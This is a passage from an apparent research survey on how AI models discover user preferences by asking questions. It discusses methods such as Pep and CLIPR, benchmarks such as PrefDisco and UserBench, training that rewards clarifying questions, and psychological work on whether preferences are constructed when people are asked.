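H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the average is over the answers the user might give. In the invented example, a question about tone would have a high gain because it helps separate the two types of user. The answer to a question about spelling conventions might be just as uncertain but reveal nothing about the user's other preferences.

In one published example, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. One wants a casual answer and the other a formal one. Pep first asks both about conversational tone. When the casual user rates it 5, Pep asks about humor, real-world examples, storytelling and analogies. When the formal user rates it 1, Pep asks about formal definitions, structure, coverage and precise language. It finds all three preferences for each user.

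### What Pep gains by asking

Bose and colleagues tested Pep on simulated users who wanted explanations of problems in medicine, competition mathematics, social situations and common sense. They used data from *PrefDisco*, with 100 problems per subject and 50 users per problem, and kept a fifth of the problems for testing.

They compared it with four alternatives. The first, prompting, instructs Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to ask about the user's preferences. The second, CollabLLM, is a version of the same model trained to be more interactive in general. The third is a version trained to ask better questions through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever the model did in conversations that ended with a good score. The last, the population average, asks nothing and assumes every user has typical preferences.

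The table gives alignment as a share of the oracle result:

share = 100 × (score − generic score) / (oracle score − generic score)

A response written with no information about the user scores 0%, and one written from the user's actual profile scores 100%.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social situations | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 22% | 29% | 31% | 18% |
| CollabLLM | 20% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
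| Reinforcement learning | 71% | 76% | 71% | 55% |
| Population average | 73% | 74% | 82% | 72% |
| Pep | 77% | 80% | 87% | 78% |

Bose and colleagues emphasize that Pep averages 80.8% and reinforcement learning 68.5%, but using the population average, with no questions asked, scores 75.5%. Pep's five questions therefore add about five percentage points, and the model trained with reinforcement learning does worse than the population average in three of the four subjects.

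In social situations and common sense, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored lower after 15 questions than Pep did after one. Pep starts from the population's average preferences, which alone were enough to beat that model, so most of its lead there was in place before it asked anything.

The scoring helps explain why typical preferences work so well. GPT-4.1 receives a value for every attribute, but the judge grades only the two to four attributes in the user's profile. A response that adds analogies for someone who doesn't care about them loses no points, though a real user might find it cluttered. An assistant can therefore score well without knowing which attributes matter, as long as it guesses the right value for most of them.

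The simulated users must also have fairly similar tastes. If half of them wanted as much technical language as possible and half wanted none, a response written for the average user would suit neither group. A benchmark whose users disagreed more would leave more room for Pep's questions to improve the responses.

### Whether the comparison is fair to language models

Pep and the population average both use complete profiles of other users, which the prompted model doesn't have. Much of the large gap between Pep and prompting may therefore come from knowing what users in this benchmark usually want, so the gap doesn't show that language models are bad at inferring preferences from answers.

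The prompted model may also have had less freedom to guess than Pep and the population average, which both fill in every attribute. Bose and colleagues publish two versions of the model's instructions. One tells it to infer the complete profile, and the other tells it to list only preferences supported by evidence from the conversation. A model that followed the second version would leave most attributes blank.

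The model's small size is probably not the main explanation. Li and colleagues prompted 21 commercial models to ask questions in the same four subjects, and the best results were 36% in medicine, 40% in mathematics, 29% in social situations and 25% in common sense. The conditions differed because the commercial models could stop asking early and Bose and colleagues had removed the most common attributes. The commercial models also date from 2024 and 2025. A current large model with the same population data in its prompt would be a much better comparison.

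Reinforcement learning had access to the same preferences, but in a less useful form. The model received one score at the end of each conversation, and that score doesn't show which of the five questions helped. With 20 attributes, there are about 1.9 million possible sequences of five questions. Bose and colleagues argue that trying so many sequences makes learning very inefficient, whereas a complete profile shows directly which preferences occur together.

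Pep needs complete profiles, covering every attribute, from many people before it can help a new user, and companies may find these hard to collect. The attributes must be listed in advance, so Pep can't discover that a user cares about something not on the list. It also receives clean numerical answers, while a real user might reply, "Keep it simple, but don't talk down to me."

Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 to generate the user profiles, so the patterns that Pep learned partly reflect which preferences those models tend to combine. Real preferences may be less predictable, which would weaken Pep's inferences. Bose and colleagues also warn that learned correlations may contain social biases.

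### When a different answer leads to a different question

Pep changes its next question in response to the user's answer more often than the model trained with reinforcement learning. Bose and colleagues measure this as adaptivity:

adaptivity = P(next question differs | same history, same question, different answers)

The comparison is between two users whose answers were identical until the current question.

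| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social situations | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 17% | 29% | 29% | 22% |
| CollabLLM | 28% | 44% | 75% | 37% |
| Reinforcement learning | 21% | 0% | 28% | 22% |
| Pep | 49% | 39% | 62% | 43% |

In mathematics, the model trained with reinforcement learning asked every user the same questions, yet its alignment was 76%, second only to Pep. CollabLLM was more adaptive than Pep in two subjects but never scored above 26% for alignment. Its questions varied but stayed general, such as asking about the user's background and then how they like to learn. These results support Bose and colleagues' conclusion that changing the question is not enough.

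A method that picks its questions at random would also score very high on this measure, because it would almost always ask two users different things, whatever they answered. In mathematics and social situations, Bose and colleagues chose a version of Pep that picks at random among the most uncertain attributes instead of always taking the top one, so some of its 39% and 62% may be noise. Pep still reached 49% and 43% in medicine and common sense, where its rule had no random element, so much of its adaptivity is probably real. Measuring how often the question changes when two users give the same answer would show how much to subtract for randomness.

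In another experiment, Bose and colleagues tested whether adaptive questions help by keeping Pep's predictions but replacing its choice of questions with random ones. After five questions, adaptive questioning had closed 24% of the gap between the population average and the user's true preferences, and random questioning had closed 21%. Random questioning needed one more question to reach the same level.

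The difference is even harder to see in the original scores. Random questions averaged between 4.32 and 4.43 out of 5 in the four subjects, and the best adaptive method in each subject was only about 0.01 higher. The scores varied by 0.01 to 0.04 from one trial to another.

Removing the links between preferences hurt performance far more. Without them, Pep stayed close to the population average however many questions it asked, because each answer was useful for only one attribute. Most of Pep's gain over the population average therefore comes from drawing conclusions from the answers, and very little from adapting its questions to them. Adaptive questions might matter more if users disagreed more sharply or if Pep could ask only one or two questions.

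### Preferences written as rules

Pep stores what it learns about a user as numbers, which the user would find hard to check. CLIPR, a method from *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026), writes preferences as rules in ordinary language.

CLIPR starts with about ten sample requests and the possible actions for each, without being told which action the user prefers. A language model looks for attributes on which the actions differ and which the user hasn't yet discussed. If the choices include iced tea, water and hot coffee, it might ask about temperature. It asks up to ten questions, stopping early if it judges that it has enough information, and then writes a numbered list of rules. This leaves fewer attributes to ask about, because the model considers only those that could change one of its decisions.

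In one conversation, the user said they always want cold drinks, prefer them plain or lightly sweet, and avoid caffeine after 2 p.m. CLIPR's rules included "Always serve drinks cold" and a rule against caffeine after lunch. The caffeine rule is close to what the user said, but someone who eats lunch at noon might not be served coffee at 1 p.m. Because the rule is written in words, the user can notice the mistake and correct it.

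The assistant then uses the rules to make decisions, and the user accepts each decision or names the right one. If accuracy drops unusually far below its earlier average, CLIPR may ask another question and propose a new rule. It keeps the new rule only if that rule would have done at least as well on the decisions made since the last update.

Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR with Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano. The tasks were to choose what a household robot should do in a kitchen, where it should put misplaced objects, and which object it should fetch. The table gives the average share of decisions that matched the user's preferences.

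| Method | Kitchen requests | Tidying | Fetching objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 50% | 28% | 31% |
| Transcript of a conversation with the user (GATE) | 64% | 34% | 60% |
| Preferences inferred from corrections (CIPHER) | 73% | 44% | 58% |
| CLIPR | 83% | 48% | 67% |

CLIPR did best in all three tasks, but in tidying its lead over CIPHER was small compared with the differences among the four models. It was also least accurate in tidying, where preferences cover many combinations of objects and places. A short list of rules probably works best when one rule applies to many decisions.

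GATE also interviews the user but keeps the transcript instead of writing rules. Hyk and Saisubramanian take CLIPR's lead over GATE as evidence that rules work better than transcripts. They may be right, but CLIPR also gets feedback on its decisions and can revise what it learned, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing rules.

They also tested CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER with 30 people aged 18 to 30. On requests similar to the sample ones, CLIPR was right 84% of the time and GATE 70%. On less familiar requests, CLIPR scored 87% and GATE 85%, a difference that was not statistically significant. All but one participant agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately. Because the researchers used a fixed preference profile and marked the correct actions in advance, the accuracy figures seem to measure agreement with that profile more than with each participant's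 own tastes.

Rules have practical advantages even where they aren't more accurate. A different language model can use them, often with little loss of accuracy, and CLIPR needed up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER. Hyk and Saisubramanian also had a simulated user give deliberately misleading answers to CLIPR's clarifying questions. Checking the resulting rule changes against past decisions led CLIPR to reject 25 of 33. But this check requires reliable feedback on those decisions, and many users will not tell an assistant each time whether it chose correctly.

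### Weighing one preference against another

Rules are less helpful when they conflict. If one rule favors healthy drinks and another favors cold ones, the assistant still has to choose when the only healthy drink is hot. One of CLIPR's example revisions prioritizes a drink that is both healthy and cold, but it doesn't determine what to choose when no drink is both.

The best choice can depend on how much weight the user gives each attribute. Suppose one hotel scores 0.9 for price and 0.3 for quiet, while another scores 0.4 for price and 0.9 for quiet. If the user gives price a weight of 0.6 and quiet 0.4, the cheaper hotel wins by 0.66 to 0.60. If both weights are 0.5, the quieter hotel wins by 0.65 to 0.60. An assistant that knows only that the user likes cheap, quiet hotels may therefore recommend the wrong one.

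*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) presents a method for this kind of choice. A language model turns what the user says they want into a weight for each numerical attribute. A program scales the attributes from 0 to 1, multiplies them by the weights, and finds the option with the highest total. The language model then revises the weights over several rounds. In the hotel example, "I'd like somewhere cheap and quiet" could mean weights of 0.6 and 0.4 or equal weights, so the result would depend on which weights the model assigned.

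Most experiments on many attributes barely test whether a model can weigh preferences against each other. Tsaknakis and colleagues require every preference to be satisfied, so no preference counts for more than another. In the study by Bose and colleagues, the judge weights the attributes, but Pep predicts a profile of attributes and values without weights. Many of those attributes also concern style and often don't conflict, since a response can be both precise and well structured. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't cover conflicts between what a user prefers in different contexts.

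The flight test by Qiu and colleagues comes closer, because its users trade price against duration, stops and departure time. Gemma 2 9B barely improved on this test when it received the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions about the user, so at least for this small 2024 model, weighing the options was a serious difficulty apart from inferring the preferences.

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) also divides the work between a language model and a statistical method. The system talks to an investor, maintains an explicit model of what the investor wants, and uses Bayesian methods to choose questions. Its performance was measured by regret, which is how much worse a recommended portfolio is for the investor than the best one available. In the first few questions, GUIDE had lower regret than assistants that used only a language model. The investors were simulated, so their preferences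 were precise enough to calculate the best portfolio, but a real investor may not be able to say how much return they would give up for less risk.

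## Asking questions: how many, which ones and when to stop

At every turn of a conversation, an assistant can ask the user something or stop and answer. In *PrefDisco*, Li and colleagues write this choice as

aₜ ∈ {ask(θ) for any relevant attribute θ} ∪ {answer}

where aₜ is what the assistant does at turn t. A question can improve the eventual answer, but it also costs the user time and patience. The assistant therefore has to pick good questions and notice when the next one isn't worth asking.

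### Choosing the most informative question

The usual measure of a good question is its expected information gain. To calculate it, an assistant needs a list of things the user might want and an estimate of how someone who wanted each one would answer. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) used GPT-4 to estimate the answers.

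In the test, the user wants one of ten similar products, such as hair oils. GPT-4 writes eight possible yes-or-no questions and uses each product's description to predict how someone who wanted that product would answer them. A program then asks the question with the highest information gain and rules out the products that don't fit the reply.

As in the headache example, a question that splits the remaining possibilities evenly gains the most.

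Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran 150 of these shopping tasks, with GPT-4 also playing the user. They compared their method with GPT-4 choosing its questions freely and with GPT-4 reasoning first about what to ask. All three versions used the same procedure to choose a product from the answers, so only the questions differed. Their method did better after three questions than the others did after four.

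Its advantage appeared only from the second question, and simple arithmetic can explain why. Any yes-or-no question that separates the ten products creates two groups, and a random pick from the correct group is right 20% of the time, whether the groups have five products each or one and nine. An even split helps later, because the next question can divide either group again. With the best possible questions, the success rate would be 40% after two questions and 80% after three.

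The method needs a short list of candidates, exactly one of which the user wants. Someone who wants help with a proof has no such list. The method may also need 80 checks (eight questions for each of ten products) before the user sees the first question.

Later methods relax some of these conditions. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) estimates information gain from the language model's own predictions, and reports large improvements over ordinary prompting in 20 Questions and in inferring preferences. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang and Zollo, 2025) trains a model to simulate a person's future answers instead of describing the hidden preferences directly, then looks for the questions that would most reduce the model's uncertainty about those answers. This method beat the alternatives in 20 Questions, opinion polling and student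 assessment. Pep also uses the links between answers, but only for attributes on a fixed list.

### When another question is worth it

Information gain alone doesn't tell an assistant when to stop, because there is nearly always something left to learn. It also ignores harm, which is why it ranks "Are you pregnant?" so low in the headache example. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes a rule that deals with both problems by measuring how much a question would improve the assistant's decision:

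net value = expected benefit after the answer − expected benefit of acting now − cost of asking

The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, and stops when no question has a net value above zero.

Suppose an assistant is recommending a painkiller to users with headaches. In this invented example, ibuprofen scores 10 points for users who aren't pregnant and −500 for those who are, while a milder painkiller scores 8 for everybody. If 2% of users are pregnant, recommending ibuprofen to everyone averages −0.2 points, so the best reply without asking is the milder painkiller, which averages 8. If the assistant asks about pregnancy first, it can recommend the milder painkiller to pregnant users and ibuprofen to the other 98%, which raises the average to 9.96.

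Suppose also that half of users want a brief reply and half want a reassuring one, and that the right tone is worth half a point. A guess would score a quarter of a point on average, so asking gains another quarter. If each question deducts one point, the two compare as follows.

| Question | Information gain | Benefit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you pregnant? | 0.14 bits | 1.96 | 0.96 |
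| Should the reply be brief or reassuring? | 1 bit | 0.25 | −0.75 |

The assistant should ask about pregnancy, guess the tone and answer. Information gain would have put the questions in the opposite order.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds the same comparison between asking and acting into an assistant. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people decide in a similar way, asking when uncertain mainly if a mistake would have serious consequences. How much a question burdens the user may also depend on what else they are doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person supervising several tasks at once, for whom a question about one task takes attention that another may need.

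These rules are only as reliable as the numbers they use, and nobody knows exactly how many points a needless question takes away. A rule that evaluates only the next question can also stop too early, when two answers would be useful together but neither would help alone.

### What models do when they decide for themselves

PrefDisco tests how models make these decisions without a special method. Li and colleagues presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. They turned ten existing tests into conversations. The tests cover mathematics, logic, science, medicine, general knowledge, common sense and social situations. They took 100 problems from each test and paired each problem with ten invented users, making 10,000 scenarios. They tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from 2024 and 2025.

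Each model answered with only the problem (the baseline), with the user's whole profile (the oracle condition), and with instructions to find out the user's preferences in up to five turns (the discovery condition). GPT-4.1 graded how well each response suited the user. The normalized score is the gain over the baseline from asking, as a percentage of the gain from having the whole profile. Bose and colleagues used the same measure for Pep. A negative score means the response suited the user less well than the baseline response.

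The score was negative for 61 of the 210 model-test pairs (29.0%). In an earlier workshop version by Li and colleagues, which covered 22 models, the figure was 42.6%. Dropping one model can't explain the change, because that would remove at most ten of roughly 94 negative pairs and leave at least 40% of the remaining pairs negative. Something else about the models or the test must have changed too.

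The table shows averages calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Average score | Models below zero (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 12 | 5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 10 | 4 |
| MascQA (materials science) | 9 | 6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 9 | 5 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 8 | 5 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 7 | 3 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 6 | 6 |
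| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 5 | 6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 2 | 10 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0 | 11 |

The overall average is about 7, so asking usually helped, but only by a small fraction of what was possible. The average seems a fairer summary than the 29%, since 38 of the 61 negative scores were within ten points of zero.

### How a question can make an answer worse

In one published example, the user, Le Thi Lan, is a 70-year-old flower arranger in Hanoi who needs to know how many students at a party like to dance. Claude 3.5 Haiku first asked whether she wanted to go through the solution step by step, and she did. It then used its second question to confirm percentages she had already given. Its final response scored 2.56 out of 5, below the baseline's 2.82. The oracle response, which compared the students to flowers in a bouquet, scored 4.06.

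The baseline and discovery responses contained almost the same algebra, but the discovery response left out a final check that had earned the baseline some credit for supporting trial and error. The judge was also inconsistent. Although both responses were about the same party with dancers, it gave the baseline 1 out of 5 for real-world connection and the discovery response 3, on the grounds that such a party loosely resembles event planning.

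Lan's profile has 23 attributes, and none has more than 5.4% of the weight. Five perfect questions about one attribute each would cover at most 27% of what she cares about, unless the assistant could infer other attributes from her answers. One and a half questions would cover at most about 8%. If other profiles are similar, we should expect models that ask so few questions to score roughly 7 on average. The profiles Bose and colleagues used to test Pep are much easier to discover because they have only two to four attributes per user.

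It's also unclear how many of these attributes would matter to a real person in Lan's position. Three graduate students judged which attributes were relevant in 20 scenarios, and Li and colleagues report that the students agreed with the majority vote 61.5% of the time on average. That can't be right, because when three people answer yes or no, at least two are always in the majority, so the average can't fall below 67%. The figure may instead be how often the benchmark's labels matched the majority, in which case the labels did only somewhat better than a coin toss.

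### Why the normalized score is unstable

Lan's conversation has a normalized score of −21 because the response scored 0.26 points below the baseline, and the gap between baseline and oracle was 1.24. If the oracle response had scored 3.02, the gap would have been 0.20, and the same loss would have given −130. When the gap is small, a slight inconsistency in the judge's grades can change the normalized score a lot.

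If the oracle response did worse than the baseline, the score would have the wrong sign, and a harmful conversation would look helpful. As long as the oracle does better, a small gap between the two changes the size of the score but not its sign. The count of 61 negative pairs is therefore more reliable than extreme scores such as −50.4 for OpenAI's o3 on LogiQA.

The gap also makes it harder to compare models. A model that uses preferences poorly gains little from the full profile, so a modest gain from asking can give it a high score.

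### The loss of accuracy

Personalization also led to more wrong answers. Average accuracy across all tests was 65.2% in the baseline, 61.8% when models received the preferences and 60.1% when they had to ask. Two thirds of the loss therefore occurred even when models didn't have to ask. The effect varied by subject, with a loss of 12.1% on AIME and a gain of 5.4% on CommonsenseQA.

Li and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning on mathematical problems. They think this training rewards a narrow set of solution methods, so a model does badly when a user's preferences call for a different one. For example, an archaeological surveyor named Dmitri wanted little abstract algebra and many analogies to coordinate systems. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved his problem about number bases correctly in the baseline but got it wrong when it personalized the answer.

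This explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by comparing the same model before and after such training. The published results don't clearly favor it. OpenAI trained both o3 and o4-mini heavily with reinforcement learning, yet o4-mini's alignment score was positive on all ten tests, averaging 20, while o3's averaged −5. Those scores measure alignment rather than accuracy, but Li and colleagues offer the same explanation for why older models sometimes aligned better.

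The loss may have simpler explanations. A competition problem may be harder for anybody without algebra. The final instruction in Lan's conversation also described matching her preferences as the model's "primary goal", which could make any model less careful about the mathematics. A control with an equally long profile that was irrelevant to the solution would show how much of the loss comes from distraction.

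### Whether more questions would help

The models asked only 1.42 or 1.48 questions on average (the study gives both figures), though they had five turns. Pairs in which the model asked more questions tended to have better alignment (correlation 0.445), and the number of questions accounts for about a fifth of the variation in scores (0.198). The relationship was about four times as steep for Google's models as for Anthropic's, which suggests that the quality of the questions matters too.

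This doesn't show that a model would improve if it asked more, because models that ask more may also be better at using the answers. Li and colleagues therefore forced models to ask exactly two, four or eight questions. Asking more questions improved alignment in common sense and social situations but worsened it in MATH-500 and MascQA.

The researchers conclude that models have a basic difficulty in combining preferences with formal reasoning. But a model that has to ask eight questions may run out of good ones and use the rest to ask about details of the problem, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with its second question. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers could give models eight good questions along with the answers. Some newer models already ask far more questions without being forced to, but often about the wrong things, so the number of questions alone is a poor target for developers.

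### Travelers who only hint

The users in PrefDisco answer directly. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulates travelers who reveal their preferences gradually and indirectly. For instance, a user who wants a direct flight says that their schedule is always packed and that they like routes with little time in transit. The assistant has to ask about the preference and then interpret the hint.

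Each of the 471 test scenarios involves two to four bookings, such as a flight and a hotel. The assistant has 20 turns to question the user, search for options and recommend one per booking. The search returns 18 options for each booking. Three of them suit the user, and one of those three is the cheapest. Every fifth search fails, as a search on a real website might.

The table shows how often each model chose a suitable option, how often it chose the cheapest one, and what share of the user's preferences it uncovered by asking.

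| Model | Suitable option | Cheapest suitable option | Preferences found by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 20% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 25% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32% | 26% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22% | 15% | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21% | 15% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 12% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20% | 16% | 16% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 14% | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 10% | 13% |
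| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 7% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 5% | 11% |

On average, the models chose a suitable option 22% of the time, which is apparently the source of the study's headline figure of 20%. A model that found all 18 options and picked one at random would choose a suitable one 17% of the time, so several of the smaller models did no better than chance. All the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the cheapest suitable option more often than the 6% expected from random picks, perhaps because prices are visible without asking anything.

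Qian and colleagues find that models often guess early. When GPT-4o recommended something suitable, it took about four turns on average, out of 20 allowed. Allowing more turns didn't reliably help, because longer conversations often became repetitive or drifted off topic.

In another version of the test, the models could recommend several options for each booking. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 36% to 73%, while the share of preferences it learned, including those the user volunteered, fell from 27% to 15%. It seems to have covered more possibilities instead of finding out which one was right, leaving the traveler to choose among them.

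The simulated traveler is unusually strict about questions. If an assistant asks, "Do you have any preferences for the car?", the traveler replies that the question is too vague. A real traveler would probably say that they want an automatic, or room for a pushchair. Under this strict rule, only 28% of GPT-4o's messages to the traveler were valid questions about a preference the traveler held, and real people would have told it more. The rule explains only part of the failure, though. The simulated traveler volunteers a preference after three turns without a valid question, so a model could learn more preferences by continuing the conversation, yet even Claude Sonnet 4 had been told only 34% of them by the end.

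Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered more preferences than GPT-4o but recommended suitable options slightly less often. Scores also fell when a single booking had more preferences, even when the total for the trip stayed the same. This is consistent with the task's design, in which one hotel has to satisfy all of the hotel preferences at once.

### Why training may discourage questions

Companies commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare possible replies and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) that this discourages assistants from asking questions because raters judge only the next reply.

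Suppose someone asks about a "football" record. One reply gives a full answer on the assumption that they mean American football, and another asks which sport they mean. A rater comparing the two may well prefer the first because it is complete. The benefit of asking would appear a turn later, after the rating.

Zhang and colleagues rated a model's response only after simulating the rest of the conversation. For each request, they simulated several users who meant different things. If the model asked a question, each user replied and received a final answer. The preferred response was the one that satisfied the most users, with ties going to the direct answer. If a request has three meanings, a direct answer can satisfy one user in three, while asking a good question first can satisfy all of them.

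They trained three small models on factual questions from Google searches. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a system gives the answers users expected and falls when it gives others.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, from examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, with ratings of the question alone | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
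| Always ask, with ratings of the final answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Rating the outcome improved F1 by 4 to 6 points over rating the question alone, which shows that single-reply ratings are poor at identifying useful questions. Every model in that comparison always asked a question, so the result doesn't directly show that single-reply ratings make models ask fewer questions.

The measured gain from asking is probably larger than it would be with real users, because GPT-4 played the users and saw the correct answer while replying. Zhang and colleagues removed replies that contained the answer, but hints could remain. Llama 2's F1 rose from 25 to 38 even on requests with only one meaning, where there was nothing to clarify. Someone who asks a factual question because they don't know the answer can't give such hints.

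In another version, Llama 2 could choose whether to ask. It asked about 56% of the time, and its F1 was 24.3, much closer to the score for answering directly. It was better than chance at recognizing when it could answer correctly on its own (62% against 55%), but barely better than chance at recognizing which requests people considered ambiguous (54% against 52%). Learning when to ask seems harder than learning what to ask.

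### Rewarding the whole conversation

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extends the same idea to longer conversations. After each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for up to three more turns. The reply's reward depends on whether the task succeeded, how engaging the conversation was and how much the user had to read and write.

In one example of how this changes the incentive, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The original model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes the program immediately and removes common words without asking, although the user wanted to keep them. The trained model first asks how the program should work. The immediate program scored higher on an ordinary rating of helpfulness, but the questions scored much higher on a reward that included the next two turns. In document editing, rewards that included future turns also produced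 better results than rewards for the current reply alone, even when both counted success, effort and engagement. This supports the training explanation more directly than the F1 scores do.

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the same model instructed to ask questions. With one version of the training, correct solutions rose from 12.5% to 16.5% in mathematics and from 11% to 13% in programming, so the model still failed most of the time.

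Training on programming conversations also made the model more likely to ask for clarification when a question about a text was ambiguous. It did so for 53% of these questions, compared with 16% before training and 15% for GPT-4o. But it also asked for clarification on 28% of the questions that were already clear, up from 10%.

In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%, compared with the original model. Participants took longest with the model that was only instructed to ask questions, and one complained that it kept repeating the same ones. The trained model had a milder form of this problem, as one participant said it asked for information they had already given.

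CollabLLM learned to ask questions in general rather than to find a particular user's preferences. This is probably why it did much worse in the Pep experiments than the model Bose and colleagues rewarded for satisfying those preferences.

*UserRL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to conversations with simulated users, including a travel task based on UserBench. Simulated users allow far more practice than real people could provide, but a model may also learn habits that work only in simulation. For example, if the simulated traveler rejects every general question, the model may learn to ask about one narrow detail at a time, which a real traveler might find exhausting. To limit this risk, Zhang and colleagues used one simulated user for training and a different one for testing.

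Tests with real people are a better safeguard, but they are still rare. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that UserRL's preliminary study with people had only five participants and used a simplified procedure that was vulnerable to data leakage.

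## Preferences the user has not yet formed

Someone buying their first hiking boots can tell an assistant their size and budget. But if the assistant asks how deep the lugs (the rubber studs on the sole) should be, they may have no answer, because they have never heard of lugs. Unlike most of the simulated users so far, this buyer may not have formed a preference yet, in which case even asking a well-chosen question won't reveal one.

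Psychologists and economists were arguing about such cases long before language models existed.

### Whether there is anything to find

In the title of a 1991 article on eliciting people's values, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked, "Is there anything in there?" Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, made the same argument about shoppers. People can process only limited information, so they often have no well-defined preference and construct one in a way that suits the task.

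Much of the evidence comes from preference reversals. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran one study in a Las Vegas casino, where they offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth nine chips on average.

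When people chose between these two bets, they split about evenly. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% did so. Slovic thinks people who name a price start from the 79 chips and don't adjust far enough downward.

Two fair ways of asking about a preference can produce different answers, which suggests that people form some preferences only when asked. In another experiment that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road safety program that saved more lives over a cheaper one. Other people received the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two programs equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied that they would choose the program that saved more lives.

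An assistant may need to know how much a user values quiet compared with price. It might infer one set of weights by showing the user two hotels and asking which is better, and quite different weights by asking how much extra the user would pay for a quiet room, even if the user answers both questions honestly.

Economists have mostly taken the opposite view. In *Elicitation of Preferences*, Fischhoff and Manski (2000) write that economists treat preferences as the basic given in human behavior and infer them from what people do instead of asking. On this view, the gamblers had preferences but made mistakes in reporting them.

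Some experiments support this. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the casino result with an experiment designed to avoid 13 possible flaws, but to their surprise the reversals persisted. Two later teams eliminated the reversals in markets where people repeated the task, received feedback and paid heavily for inconsistent choices. The practice may have uncovered a stable preference or trained people to have a consistent one, but hardly anyone gets that much practice at buying something like hiking boots.

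Each view may be right about different choices. Slovic applies his view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. But the traveler who avoids spicy food in Mumbai would probably say so no matter how an assistant asked.

Many cases fall in between. An assistant that tells the pregnant woman about the risk of ibuprofen gives her a fact from which a preference follows, because she already wants a healthy baby. The new hiker is in a similar position, since they already want to avoid slipping. But someone who asks for a personal essay in a "unique" tone, and can't say more than that, may have no settled aim from which a preference could follow.

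Simon and colleagues (2008) note that people also revise their preferences while making a decision. In a study in *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), three people each used an interface-generating system in six or seven sessions over three to four days. Several of their preferences about how the system should consult them had settled by the second session. But in the fifth or seventh session, two of them were still changing how finished they wanted a draft to be before they commented on it, because this depended on what the draft was for.

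### What it takes to form a preference

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) applies the constructive view to AI assistants, using the hiking boots as an example. It classifies attributes by what a person needs before forming a preference, using categories from the economics of information.

- **Search attributes**, such as price and size, are ones the user can state when asked.
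- **Experience attributes** are ones on which the user recognizes what they like only after seeing some options. A hiker might not know how bulky a boot they would put up with until they had looked at a few.
- **Credence attributes** require an explanation first. Lug depth affects which terrain a boot is safe on, and someone who doesn't know this can't say what depth they want, even with five pairs in front of them.

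An assistant that relies only on questions can therefore fail, even if the questions are good. It also has to show examples and explain things the user didn't know to ask about. Otherwise, the hiker may not be able to pick out the right boots even if they are among the assistant's recommendations.

Saracay and colleagues tested the classification on 25 mostly young people recruited by word of mouth. Each participant imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten attributes, including price, neckline, material and shoulder style. They could state a preference, say they didn't care, or say they weren't sure and ask for examples or an explanation.

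All 25 participants asked for help with at least one attribute. Of these, 44% used both examples and explanations, and 56% used only one. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. The same attribute was often easy for one person and difficult for another. Gender was the only attribute that everyone treated the same way.

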